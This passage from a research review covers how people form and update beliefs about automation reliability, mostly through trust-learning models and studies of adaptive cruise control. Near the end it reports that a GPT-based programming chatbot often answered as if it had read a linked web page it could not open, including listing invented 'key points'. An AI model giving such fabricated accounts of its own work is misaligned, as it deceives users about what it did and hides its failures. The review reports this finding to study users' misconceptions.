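| Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Start-high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Start-low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody warned the students about the changes. The experimenters mentioned reliability only in the three "drop" conditions, where they said the adviser had been right 90% of the time in the past.

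On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but did not fully catch up with it in the time available. The estimates also depended heavily on the latest outcome, falling after an error and rising after a correct recommendation. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave the adviser lower ratings even after it had recovered.

Relying on the latest outcome was technically a mistake in this task because the experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each block, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right. For example, if an adviser gets eight ships right out of ten and the first is wrong, it must get eight of the remaining nine right. The students could hardly have known this. Outside the laboratory, the habit often makes sense because the cause of an error, such as mud on a sensor, tends to persist.

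What people hear about a system beforehand also affects their estimates of its reliability. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated warehouse task in which everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but the experimenters told different groups that it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. People who heard 60% or 75% underestimated the aid's reliability, while those who heard 90% estimated it more accurately, perhaps because the exaggeration offset a tendency to judge errors harshly.

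### How the estimate changes

Strickland and colleagues compared several accounts of how the students estimated the system's reliability. In the formulas below, r is the user's estimate, and x is 1 if the system's latest output was right and 0 if it was wrong.

A Bayesian user who assumes that reliability never changes simply keeps count:

r = (p + successes) / (p + q + successes + failures)

The user's initial belief is equivalent to having already seen p successes and q failures. Someone who starts with p = 7.5 and q = 2.5 expects 75% reliability, as firmly as if that estimate came from ten observations. The order of outcomes does not affect this user's final estimate, and each new outcome counts for less than the one before. After 990 successes in a row, a failure would lower the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

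The delta rule instead moves the estimate part of the way towards whatever has just happened:

new r = old r + α(x − old r)

The learning rate, α, is how far the user's estimate of reliability moves toward each new outcome, as a fraction of the gap between them. An outcome from i steps ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^i in the estimate, so older outcomes count for less. A failure after a thousand successes lowers the estimate as much as a failure after ten, if the estimate was the same beforehand.

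The "two-kernel" delta rule keeps two such estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The user normally relies on the slow estimate. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the user infers that the system has changed and switches to the fast one.

This example uses a starting estimate of 0.75, a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30. These values are close to the averages that Strickland and colleagues found for students in the start-high condition. The last column shows the Bayesian user with p = 7.5 and q = 2.5 for comparison.

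| Outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Two-speed user reports | Bayesian user reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Success | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Failure | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Failure | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Success | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The first failure barely changes the figure the two-speed user reports. The second brings the gap above the threshold and cuts the figure by more than half, but one success then restores nearly all of the loss. Real students' answers were less regular, and the fitted model allows for this with random scatter that has a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the condition.

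The two-speed rule fit the students' answers best in seven of the eight conditions, judged by a score that penalises a model for each extra parameter. In the eighth, start-low, a model in which users recall a single past outcome fit better, but only because of one student with unusual answers. The ordinary delta rule also did fairly well, but no single learning rate could produce both the big reaction to the latest outcome and the slow drift over many ships. The Bayesian model did poorly because it weights old and new outcomes equally.

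### Memories instead of running totals

A delta-rule user stores only an estimate or two and forgets the events behind them. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, start from the opposite assumption, that people store individual experiences and consult them when they need to decide. Each memory records the situation, the choice and the result. How readily it comes to mind depends on its activation:

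activation = log(Σ t^(−d)) + noise

Here t is the time since each occasion on which the person had or recalled that experience, and d controls how fast memories fade. With d = 0.5, an occasion 100 steps ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as an occasion one step ago. Each repetition adds a term to the sum, so frequent experiences also stay easy to recall. The person's expectation is then a blend of past results, weighted towards active memories and memories of similar situations.

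Lebiere and colleagues compared a cognitive model with people on a search task. Before each search, people chose between an automated pointer that was right 70% of the time and a human commander who was always right but took five seconds to answer. The model's internal estimate of the pointer's reliability was close to people's ratings.

Strickland and colleagues point out that memory models and delta rules often make similar predictions on average, so a good fit for one isn't strong evidence against the other. The difference matters more for drivers, because someone who keeps only a running estimate of reliability, even a good one, can't work out that adaptive cruise control fails with stationary cars, while someone who remembers individual episodes and what was on the road could.

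### Users who learn differently, or not at all

For 83% of the students, one model was clearly better than the rest, but it was not the same model for everyone. Depending on the condition, a delta rule was best for 26% to 61% of these students. An "if it ain't broke, don't fix it" model, in which the user keeps an estimate until there is strong evidence against it and then revises it all at once, was best for 9% to 37%. The Bayesian model was best for no more than 9% in any condition.

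A model with no learning best described between 7% and 47% of the clearly classified students, depending on the condition. The figure was highest in the small-drop condition, where the experimenters told students that the adviser was 90% reliable. This was true except for 40 ships, when its reliability fell to 70%, so continuing to assume 90% was reasonable. Some of the other non-learners may have made little effort, and the proportion of non-learners would probably have been higher if the reanalysis had kept the 20 students who seemed not to be trying.

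The way researchers ask the question also affects the answer. In Hutchinson's experiments, the slider returned to 50% each time, so repeating an answer took as much effort as changing it. Earlier studies that supported the idea that people revise their estimates suddenly and occasionally had left the slider at the participant's last answer, which made it easy to leave unchanged. In *The Belief Update Gate*, a study of AI advice across several tasks, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3% of reported beliefs didn't change after feedback, though someone who gave the same number twice may have changed their mind slightly and rounded.

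The students in these experiments all did one task with one aid, and were clearly told after every decision whether it was correct. When Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random, instead of giving each its own session, the aid's reliability affected people's performance less and the correctness of the individual suggestion affected it more. Drivers get even less clear evidence, because nobody tells them whether it was an error when adaptive cruise control (ACC) slows a little late.

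### Why rare failures teach so little

Hutchinson's adviser was wrong at least 5% of the time and usually far more often, so students had plenty of failures to learn from. Consider instead a system that fails in 0.2% of uses. The chance of seeing no failure in 200 uses, if failures are independent, is

0.998^200 ≈ 67%

so about two users in three will have a perfect record to look back on. Another 27% will see exactly one failure and, if they go purely by counting, put the rate at 0.5%, which is two and a half times too high. The remaining 6% will see two or more and be further out. Nobody can observe a rate of 0.2% in 200 uses, because there is no such thing as 0.4 of a failure.

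A perfect record puts only a loose upper limit on a system's failure rate. A system that failed 1.5% of the time would still get through 200 uses without a failure about 5% of the time. The difference between failure rates of 0.2% and 1.5% hardly matters if a failure means typing something again, but it matters enormously if a failure means a collision, and 200 good trips aren't enough to tell the two rates apart. Even after 1,000 uses, 13.5% of users of a system with a 0.2% failure rate will not have seen it fail.

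The two-speed rule also suggests that users who do see a failure will soon stop worrying about another. Suppose a long run of successes has brought both of a user's estimates close to 1. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.97 and the fast one to 0.65. The gap of 0.32 is over the threshold, so the user now rates the system at 65%. After the next success, the slow estimate is still 0.97 but the fast one has risen to 0.77. The gap is back under the threshold, so the user returns to a rating of 97%. If the system fails about once in 500 uses, the use after a failure will almost certainly go well, and the user will have stopped worrying long before the next failure.

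This stretches the rule well beyond the conditions in which Strickland and colleagues tested it, and the rule was fitted to students for whom mistakes had no consequences. A driver who nearly hits a stationary lorry will presumably remember it for longer than a student remembers misclassifying a trawler. But whatever the threshold, under any delta rule with a fixed learning rate, a failure's effect on estimated reliability shrinks with each later success, and a very reliable system produces many successes.

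An aid's reliability can also drop without users being told, for instance after a software update. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) reanalysed data from 60 people whose aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0%, 5% or 10% of it. People got better at noticing the loss the longer they watched. But after 80 and 100 trials, the loss had to be larger for half of them to report a problem if the aid had started at 90% rather than 75%.

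This is odd, because a drop from 90% to 85% should be easier to detect than one from 75% to 70%. Over 100 uses, the first drop raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, when chance alone typically moves the count by about 3. The second raises it from 25 to 30, when chance moves it by about 4. One explanation is that people respond to the total number of errors they have seen, not to the increase over the usual number. If so, some of the people with the worse aid were right by accident, since they would have complained about it even if its reliability had not dropped.

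### An average does not say which cases fail

The driver approaching the stationary queue needs to know in which situations ACC fails, as well as how often. Hutchinson's students could learn only how often the adviser was wrong, because its errors were unrelated to the ship's features.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched moving coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's judgement of which colour was more numerous, and decided whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, and the AI was "right" half the time on average, so knowing its overall reliability didn't help. The only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence, which an ideal observer could use to decide correctly 97% of the time.

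Participants learned to use the AI's reported confidence within 50 trials. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably right, their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. They did as well when the AI was systematically overconfident (55% to 87%) or underconfident (62% to 88%). In a fourth condition, the experimenters reversed the signal, so that the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Accuracy in that condition began at 42%, worse than guessing, and reached only 69%.

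Li and Steyvers described the learning with a relative of the delta rule. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the user's belief that it is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the user's general trust in the AI and w is how much notice the user takes of the confidence figure. After each trial the user adjusts both in proportion to the error in v. People came in with a positive w, expecting confidence to mean something. In the reversed condition, those who learned ended with a strongly negative w of about −2.15. The 44% who didn't learn ended at about zero. They had found out that the number didn't mean what they thought, and so ignored it, but had not worked out that they could use it the other way round.

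So people can quickly learn which cases fail if something visible marks those cases and they see enough of them. Participants in this experiment each saw about 25 wrong answers, which would take about 12,500 uses at a failure rate of 0.2%. The clue was also a single number that always appeared in the same place. Participants didn't have to pick it out from other details, as a driver would from the weather, the bend in the road and the colour of the car in front.

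Suppose again that a system fails only in one kind of case, which makes up 2% of uses, and that it fails in a tenth of those cases. Then 200 uses will include about four risky cases, and a user who sees one failure will typically have seen the system handle about three others of the same kind successfully. To learn which cases are risky, the user has to find what the failure had in common with three successes that didn't stand out at the time. This is much harder than adjusting an estimate of the system's average reliability, which is one reason trainers sometimes arrange for people to experience failures during training.

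### From estimating to checking

There is little evidence that users who estimate an aid's reliability well also catch more of its failures. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Stephanie Merritt and colleagues that tested this link directly. It found no evidence that people performed better or noticed more of an aid's failures if they adjusted their estimates as its reliability changed.

Hutchinson and colleagues' results suggest part of the reason. The difference between the adviser's perceived reliability and students' confidence in their own classification predicted whether they accepted its recommendation. Two students who both thought the adviser was 75% reliable might therefore treat it differently if one thought they could do better alone. After a period of low reliability, perceived reliability and acceptance also diverged.

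Users have to decide whether to accept advice, but they can also fail to check a system that runs by itself. The best-known experiments on this are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Across two experiments, 40 participants worked with a simple flight simulation on a computer. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were supposed to notice and step in when the routine missed a malfunction.

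For some participants, the routine handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine had variable reliability caught about four-fifths.

This difference seems to have arisen because constant reliability itself allowed people to stop checking the routine, while changes in reliability kept them checking. The amount of evidence can't explain the difference, because the routine missed the same share of malfunctions in the two constant groups, on average, as in the variable group. Its failures were also not rare, since even the more reliable version missed one malfunction in eight.

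In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not reliability was constant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people missed failures because they believed the routine was infallible, since people with the same experience of it did well when they had no other task.

### The first failure after a good run

In most of these sessions, participants had already seen the automation fail, unlike a driver whose ACC has never gone wrong. People tend to respond especially poorly to the first failure of a system that has always worked, which engineering psychologists call the "first-failure effect". The effect is hard to study because each participant can experience only one first failure.

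Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used the same flight simulation but had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who were also steering and managing fuel were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting engine malfunctions when they had manual control. More of them caught the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the engine display to monitor detected it equally well in both periods.

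Some of the decline in detection is probably due to the ordinary difficulty of watching for something that hardly ever happens, rather than to carelessness after trouble-free experience. Molloy and Parasuraman also gave a third group a simple watching task, and that group's detection declined over the half-hour too. A 30-minute session can't separate this difficulty from growing confidence in the system, because the two increase together. They are less closely linked in everyday driving, where a driver may have built up confidence over a year but spend only 20 minutes driving to work.

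### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and argued that complacency depends mainly on where people direct their attention. People with several tasks shift attention from the automated one, which seems to need no supervision, to the manual ones, which will not get done otherwise. Parasuraman and Manzey also linked complacency with automation bias, arguing that both involve a lack of attention.

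Their account includes a loop. The user checks less and nothing bad happens, so checking less seems fine and the user checks even less. Noticing a failure can break the loop, but a user who has stopped looking is less likely to notice one. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, builds a similar asymmetry into a simulation of people using an AI assistant. The simulated users learn whether an answer is correct only when they verify it, and otherwise get a vaguer, more favorable impression. This is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding, but it seems to describe many kinds of software fairly well. Whether it applies to ACC depends on the failure, since a collision is hard to overlook.

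Later experiments support the attention account. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, eye-tracking studies have found that operators who miss automation failures look less at the part of the screen that shows the automated process. Researchers twice tried moving that display to the centre of the screen, but the problem persisted both times, so the display's position was not the only cause. The effect appears in experts as well as novices, which suggests that experience alone doesn't eliminate it.

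Another experiment varied the automation's reliability. People caught more failures when reliability was lower, as one would expect if they adjust their attention to the risk. But even with quite unreliable automation, they caught fewer than when monitoring by hand. Having automation at all seems to reduce attention somewhat, beyond the effect of users' beliefs about its reliability.

Results with advice, where the user has to respond each time, are less clear. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) tested aids with higher or lower reliability and with medium or high transparency about their reasoning. People with the more reliable aid rejected wrong advice slightly less often, but only in the high-transparency condition, and reliability had no significant effect overall. An increase in reliability therefore does not necessarily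 produce a matching increase in missed errors.

### Whether checking less is an error or a sensible economy

Participants in the 1993 experiments had to divide their attention among three tasks. If an automated routine corrects seven out of eight malfunctions, a participant may be right to spend most of the time on steering. Parasuraman and Manzey accept that shifting attention like this can be rational when the automation is very reliable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had gone further in 2000, arguing that nobody should call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have checked the automation.

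A standard result about inspections shows why this matters. Suppose a system fails once every T minutes on average, a check costs c, and an unnoticed failure costs k for each minute it lasts. A user who checks every s minutes will notice a failure s/2 minutes late on average, so the cost per minute is

c/s + ks/(2T)

This is lowest when s = √(2cT/k). With c = 1, k = 10 and T = 500, the best interval is 10 minutes. If the system improves so that it fails only once every 2,000 minutes, the best interval rises to 20, and the ideal user takes twice as long to notice each failure. An experimenter who measured only the delay would wrongly conclude that reliability had made this user complacent, even though the user was still checking at the best interval.

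Under the same formula, the best interval between checks grows only with the square root of T, so a system that fails a hundred times less often justifies checking a tenth as often, and no finite improvement in reliability justifies never checking. The interval depends as much on k as on T, so for a car approaching stopped traffic it is very short even if failures are extremely rare.

It is also doubtful that people who check less have weighed these things up. In the 1993 experiments, the constant groups and the variable group had the same average failure rate and the same other tasks, but differed greatly in how many failures they caught. If the variable group checked about as often as was worthwhile, the constant groups can't have done so. But the variable group may instead have checked too often, neglecting the steering to watch the gauges. Counting missed failures is not enough to settle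 this. An experimenter would have to set how much each task counts, calculate the best way to divide attention between them, and record where people looked.

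## Studies of real users over days, months and years

Participants in the laboratory experiments usually learned about an aid in a single session, and often received feedback after every decision on whether it was right. People who buy a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) get no such feedback, but they have months to learn. If ordinary use corrects mental models, studies that follow the same drivers for long enough should find that their models become more accurate.

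### Ten days in a simulator

In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator at Brunel University every day for ten days. None had used any kind of cruise control. They all read the manual for the adaptive cruise control (ACC), and an experimenter also explained it. Each day they drove for five minutes by hand and five with ACC. For one group, ACC always worked. For another, it failed every day, suddenly accelerating once the car passed 50 miles an hour. For the third, it failed on five of the ten days, in random order.

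After each day's driving, the students drew how they thought the system worked, using sticky notes labelled with features such as "set speed", "following" and "stand-by" and adding arrows between them. The notes included two features that weren't part of the system, satellite navigation and an "anti-crash control system". The manual warned drivers that ACC was not an anti-crash system.

In the group with reliable adaptive cruise control (ACC), the drawings had generally stopped changing by day 4, after roughly 20 minutes of driving with the system, but they were still incorrect. Across all three groups, 33% of the drawings included the anti-crash system, compared with 11% for satellite navigation. The drawings alone may exaggerate the belief that it was part of ACC, because giving people a note that reads "anti-crash control system" suggests that it belongs somewhere. But in their diaries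 and interviews, the drivers who included it were convinced that ACC would avoid collisions, because the car slowed down when it approached another from behind. When they crashed, they wrote that the anti-crash function was malfunctioning.

The drivers thought an anti-crash function normally slowed the car, and they blamed a fault in that function when the car didn't slow. This let them fit both successes and collisions into the wrong model. The lost driver who decided that someone must have knocked the church down reasoned in the same way.

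The drivers also missed the importance of stand-by mode, from which a driver can set a speed or resume the previous one. Kazi and colleagues scored each feature by how heavily it was linked to the others. Stand-by scored highest in the correct drawing, at 0.33. In the drivers' drawings, it averaged between 0 and 0.1 on the first day and between 0.1 and 0.2 on the last.

Trust rose only in the group with reliable adaptive cruise control (ACC), from moderate to quite high. Drivers whose ACC failed every day rated their trust as moderate throughout. Kazi and colleagues regard this as inappropriate trust, and it may be, but the rating averaged ten items, including trust in the display and the driver's confidence in their own rating. A driver who was quite sure that ACC was useless would score high on the confidence item, which would raise their trust score. The groups' ratings also differed significantly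 on only one of the ten days, and with so few drivers the study could easily have missed real differences on the others.

### Missing warnings and false ones

Kazi's drivers all started from the same manual, but Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems varied what people read before driving in a simulator study published in 2013. The doctoral thesis *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* summarises the study. They divided 51 people into three matched groups. The first read a correct description of ACC, the second an idealised one that left out its problems, and the third a description that included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway with the same ACC three times within six weeks.

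In this study, using adaptive cruise control (ACC) corrected drivers' wrong mental models of it. All the groups' models moved towards that of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers who had read nothing about ACC's problems learned about them by running into them, and drivers who had read about imaginary problems stopped expecting them.

Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers and among the over-warned drivers, who started with less of it. It fell and did not recover among drivers given the idealised description. The correctly informed drivers met the same failures on the same road, so failures alone can't explain the loss of trust. Drivers seem to have lost trust because they had no reason to expect the failures.

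The most useful result is that correctly informed drivers did less of a visual task when a situation came up that ACC might not handle. They worked on this task continuously while driving, and Beggiato and Krems took a drop in how often they completed it as a sign that they expected trouble. Drivers given the idealised description eased off only after they had met that kind of situation once. This is fairly direct evidence that knowing a limit can make people look up before anything has gone wrong, although on the second and third drives some drivers may have just remembered where the situation came up.

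The over-warned group quickly dropped its false expectations, and by the second drive was paying less attention in the situations it had been wrongly warned about. These drivers were right to relax, but drivers can also stop expecting a real problem if they never run into it, and they have no easy way to tell which of the manual's unconfirmed warnings are true.

### Levelling off on the road

Fading of this kind turned up on real roads in the two-month study mentioned at the beginning, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen people who had never used ACC read the owner's manual and then drove a test car along the same route ten times. Their learning, trust and acceptance all followed the "power law of learning", under which each drive adds less than the one before. In a simple version, what a driver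 still has left to learn after n drives is

remaining after n drives = remaining after the first drive × n^(−c)

where c sets how fast the driver learns. If c is 0.7 (an invented value), the driver learns 68% of the remaining material between the first and fifth drives, and only another 12% in the five after that. In the study, the curves levelled off after the fifth drive, which came to 185 km or three and a half hours at the wheel.

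These drivers followed one route, and after five trips they had probably learned most of what they could from it, so the level learning curve does not show that they understood the system. Meanwhile, they were forgetting the limits they never encountered, so Beggiato and colleagues recommend periodically reminding users of a system's limits.

Another remedy is to change what drivers encounter in those first hours. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) gave drivers four simulator sessions about a week apart, each with five "edge cases", or situations at or beyond the limits of the driver-assistance system. One group met rare edge cases as well as routine ones. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, the other group took until the fourth session to understand the system as well as this group did after the first. Hours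 of use are therefore a poor measure of experience. A driver could cover thousands of kilometres of quiet motorway and learn less about the system than someone who spent one afternoon dealing with motorcycles and roadworks.

### New owners over six months

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people driving their own cars, whereas the drivers in the studies described so far used a simulator or a test car on a fixed route. They recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks, and 37 finished the study. The drivers took the same test six times over six months. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic scenes in which they said what ACC would do. Eight of the 23 questions were about what ACC does and 15 were about its limits. The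 drivers rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

| Week | Correct on what ACC does | Correct on its limits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

New owners knew what adaptive cruise control (ACC) does almost from the start, so that knowledge had little room to improve. They knew much less about its limits. They began at 57.5% on questions about its limits, compared with the 40% that someone would average by guessing at every true-or-false statement and scoring zero on the scenes.

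Six months of driving with adaptive cruise control (ACC) raised owners' scores on questions about its limits by 8.4 percentage points, or about one and a quarter more correct answers out of 15. Nearly all of that gain came in the first month. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety says in its summary that understanding improved, which is slightly stronger than the figures support. Neither the gain on limits (p = 0.07) nor the overall gain, from 68.6% to 74.9% (p = 0.08), quite reached the usual standard of significance. Some of the improvement may not have come from driving, because the owners saw the same questions six times and could have looked up the answers, and no comparison group took the tests without using ACC.

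Confidence rose much more clearly (p < 0.001), and it kept rising after the first month, when knowledge of the limits improved little. The trends in the two percentages can be compared, but the percentages themselves aren't directly comparable, because a driver with "no confidence" in any answer would still score 25% on the confidence scale.

Carney and colleagues then sorted the drivers into four groups by score and confidence. They report that the groups with weak knowledge did not improve, which makes it sound as though drivers who start out ignorant stay that way. However, they sorted the drivers by their final results, and people who finish with high scores are naturally more likely to have gone up. Subtracting each group's reported change gives its starting point:

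| Group at the final test | Drivers | Score, first to last | Confidence, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
| Low score, confident | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Low score, less confident | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

The two groups of drivers with the lowest initial scores started almost level but finished 36 points apart, so a low initial score evidently didn't determine a driver's final score. Carney and colleagues could not say what caused the difference.

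The 12 confident drivers with low scores, a third of the sample, are the most worrying. Their confidence rose by more than 18 points while their knowledge fell slightly. An earlier study by Lenneman and colleagues found a similar "misinformed" group, and Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Do I have it?* that those drivers made more lapses and errors in everyday driving.

It's easy to see how such a group could form. Suppose one driver correctly believes that ACC may miss a motorcycle and another is sure it won't. In a month without motorcycles, the car does what both drivers expect, and both have reason to feel more confident.

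### From what owners know to how they drive

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove a simulator for about 40 minutes. The pandemic kept most of the others away. Carney and colleagues analysed three events in which ACC did not respond to something ahead, timing how long each driver took to brake or steer. In two events, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle or a work zone. In the third, the car in front drifted towards the hard shoulder, and ACC lost track of it and sped up.

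Test scores did not predict response times in any of the three events. Carney and colleagues think the small sample is the most likely reason, which is plausible. A study of 27 drivers has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.5 or higher, and questionnaire scores are rarely that strongly correlated with drivers' reactions.

But the test statistics imply correlations of roughly 0.3 for the motorcycle and only 0.03 for the other two events, ignoring direction. A larger sample might well have confirmed the first. The other two show no sign of a moderate link but don't rule one out. The four groups' average scores ran from 52% to 91%, so the lack of a confirmed link can't be because the owners all knew about the same amount.

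Carney and colleagues support their explanation by adding drivers from an earlier experiment, some thoroughly trained and some barely trained. In the combined data, drivers with higher scores did respond faster. However, training may have both raised drivers' scores and made them more alert for trouble. That would produce a correlation between scores and response times in the combined group even if, among ordinary owners, those with higher scores braked no sooner than the rest.

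Another possible explanation is that a total score measures the wrong thing. Each event in the simulator depended on one particular limit. A driver could get 22 of the 23 questions right and still not know about motorcycles.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) provide some evidence that experience with adaptive cruise control (ACC) on real roads does not remove the added risk of a collision. Their 26 participants included regular ACC users and people who did not use it. Everyone drove a simulator twice, once with ACC and once by hand, and came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane on both drives. Both groups were at greater risk of a collision with ACC than without it.

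Among those users, mental models of what ACC does in this situation correlated strongly with the safety margin they kept. Trust in ACC made no difference to how people drove. After the failure, their mental models became more accurate, but their trust stayed the same. A driver can apparently learn that ACC ignores stopped cars without trusting it less overall, which seems sensible if it still works well behind moving ones.

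The study is as small as Carney's, and a correlation doesn't prove that the belief caused the safer driving. Each driver also met a stopped vehicle twice, so they may have been ready for the second one. Still, the two results fit together well if drivers' safety depends on knowing the one limit that matters at the time, rather than on how much they know about ACC overall.

Neither study shows whether people's driving gets better as they gain experience. Carney and colleagues had no simulator drive at the start of the six months to compare with the one at the end, and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compared users with non-users, who may have driven differently to begin with.

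### What owners know about their cars

Surveys can't track how a driver learns over time, but they reach many more people, including those who wouldn't volunteer for six months of tests. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) reviews earlier surveys. In 2008, Jenness and colleagues found that 72% of ACC owners did not know some of its critical limits. A year later, Dickie and Boyle found that only 42% knew all three of the limits covered in their survey. About 30% of the 130 Volvo owners in a 2012 survey did not know that ACC has trouble with bends and roundabouts. In 2021, after ACC had been on sale for many years, DeGuzman and Donmez found that 47% of owners had misconceptions, such as thinking that ACC would have no difficulty approaching a stationary vehicle.

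These surveys used different questions and covered different cars, so they can't show whether owners are becoming better or worse informed. But in none of them had owners as a group learned the limits just by driving. Dickie and Boyle also found that owners who were unaware or unsure of the limits were more willing to use ACC in situations it can't handle. This links knowledge to over-reliance, but only in what drivers said they would do.

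*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* surveyed 287 users in China whose cars could also do things like change lanes or follow traffic in a jam. The researchers grouped them by their ratings of 49 statements, and only 27 people (9%) were in the group with a relatively strong mental model of adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Their mental models were strong compared with those of the other respondents, not necessarily by a fixed standard.

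Makers of these newer systems tend to sell all the functions under one name, and the survey likewise treated them as a single system. Drivers who see one name and one button may have little reason to suspect that the functions fail in different circumstances.

Some drivers don't know which systems their cars have. Mohammad and colleagues surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars were listed in a catalogue as having both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance as standard. In the survey, 17.1% said their car did not have adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it did not have lane keeping. Respondents were slightly more confident about lane keeping, even though they were wrong about it more often.

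Drivers who had owned their car for longer were more confident in their answers, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for each further band of ownership length (p < 0.001), but they were not detectably more accurate (p = 0.41). The pattern is much the same as in Carney's study, which had a sample one-fortieth the size.

Every car in the sample was supposed to have both systems, so "yes" was always the right answer, even from a driver who simply assumed that all modern cars have everything. The survey could identify people who overlooked a system they had, but not people who imagined one they lacked. The second mistake is more dangerous, because a driver who wrongly believes the car will keep to its lane may look away, while one who doesn't know about ACC is unlikely to rely on it too much.

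Accuracy was associated with having tried the system. Confident drivers who were right most often gave "I used it" as their reason. Among doubtful drivers who were wrong, "I never tried it" and "no prior information" were unusually common reasons. Use seems to teach people that a system exists and roughly what it does, which fits the high scores of Carney's new owners on those questions, but it doesn't necessarily teach them the system's limits.

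### AI assistants that fail visibly and invisibly

Chat logs reveal more about users' beliefs than records from cars usually do, because people's requests often show what they assume. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026) searched 11,429 conversations about Python programming that people had with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024, looking for requests that assumed the chatbot had abilities it lacked. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and, unlike many assistants today, could not open web pages, run code or produce pictures.

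Researchers found 450 conversations in which users' requests suggested what they expected a chatbot to be able to do. In 221, the user seemed to expect it to read something on the internet, for instance by giving it a link to a software manual and telling it to learn from the page. In 84, the user seemed to expect it to run a program, and in 62 to produce a picture or other non-text output. These requests don't prove what users believed, since some may have just been checking whether the chatbot could do these things.

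Some users made the same mistake again, and others did not. The researchers treated each internet address as one user. Of the 144 users who expected web access, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. Of the 62 users who asked for a picture, none asked again in another conversation. If they had repeated the request at the one-in-ten rate seen for requests to run code, the chance of seeing no repeats would be about 0.15%.

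The chatbot's replies may explain why. It couldn't make pictures, and it explicitly refused in 63% of the conversations in which someone asked for one. It did so in only 25% of those in which someone gave it a link, and it often answered as if it had read the page. In one case, the "key points" it listed from a linked page were about a different method. A user who didn't open the page would have seen what looked like a good answer and could reasonably have sent another link the next day.

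This resembles the difference between adaptive cruise control that brakes too weakly and adaptive cruise control that hasn't detected the motorcycle yet, except that a fluent false answer can hide the failure even after it has happened. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that people whose requests visibly failed may have abandoned the chatbot, while those who got a convincing fake answer came back. The logs would then look the same even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

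### Carrying on with a tool one distrusts

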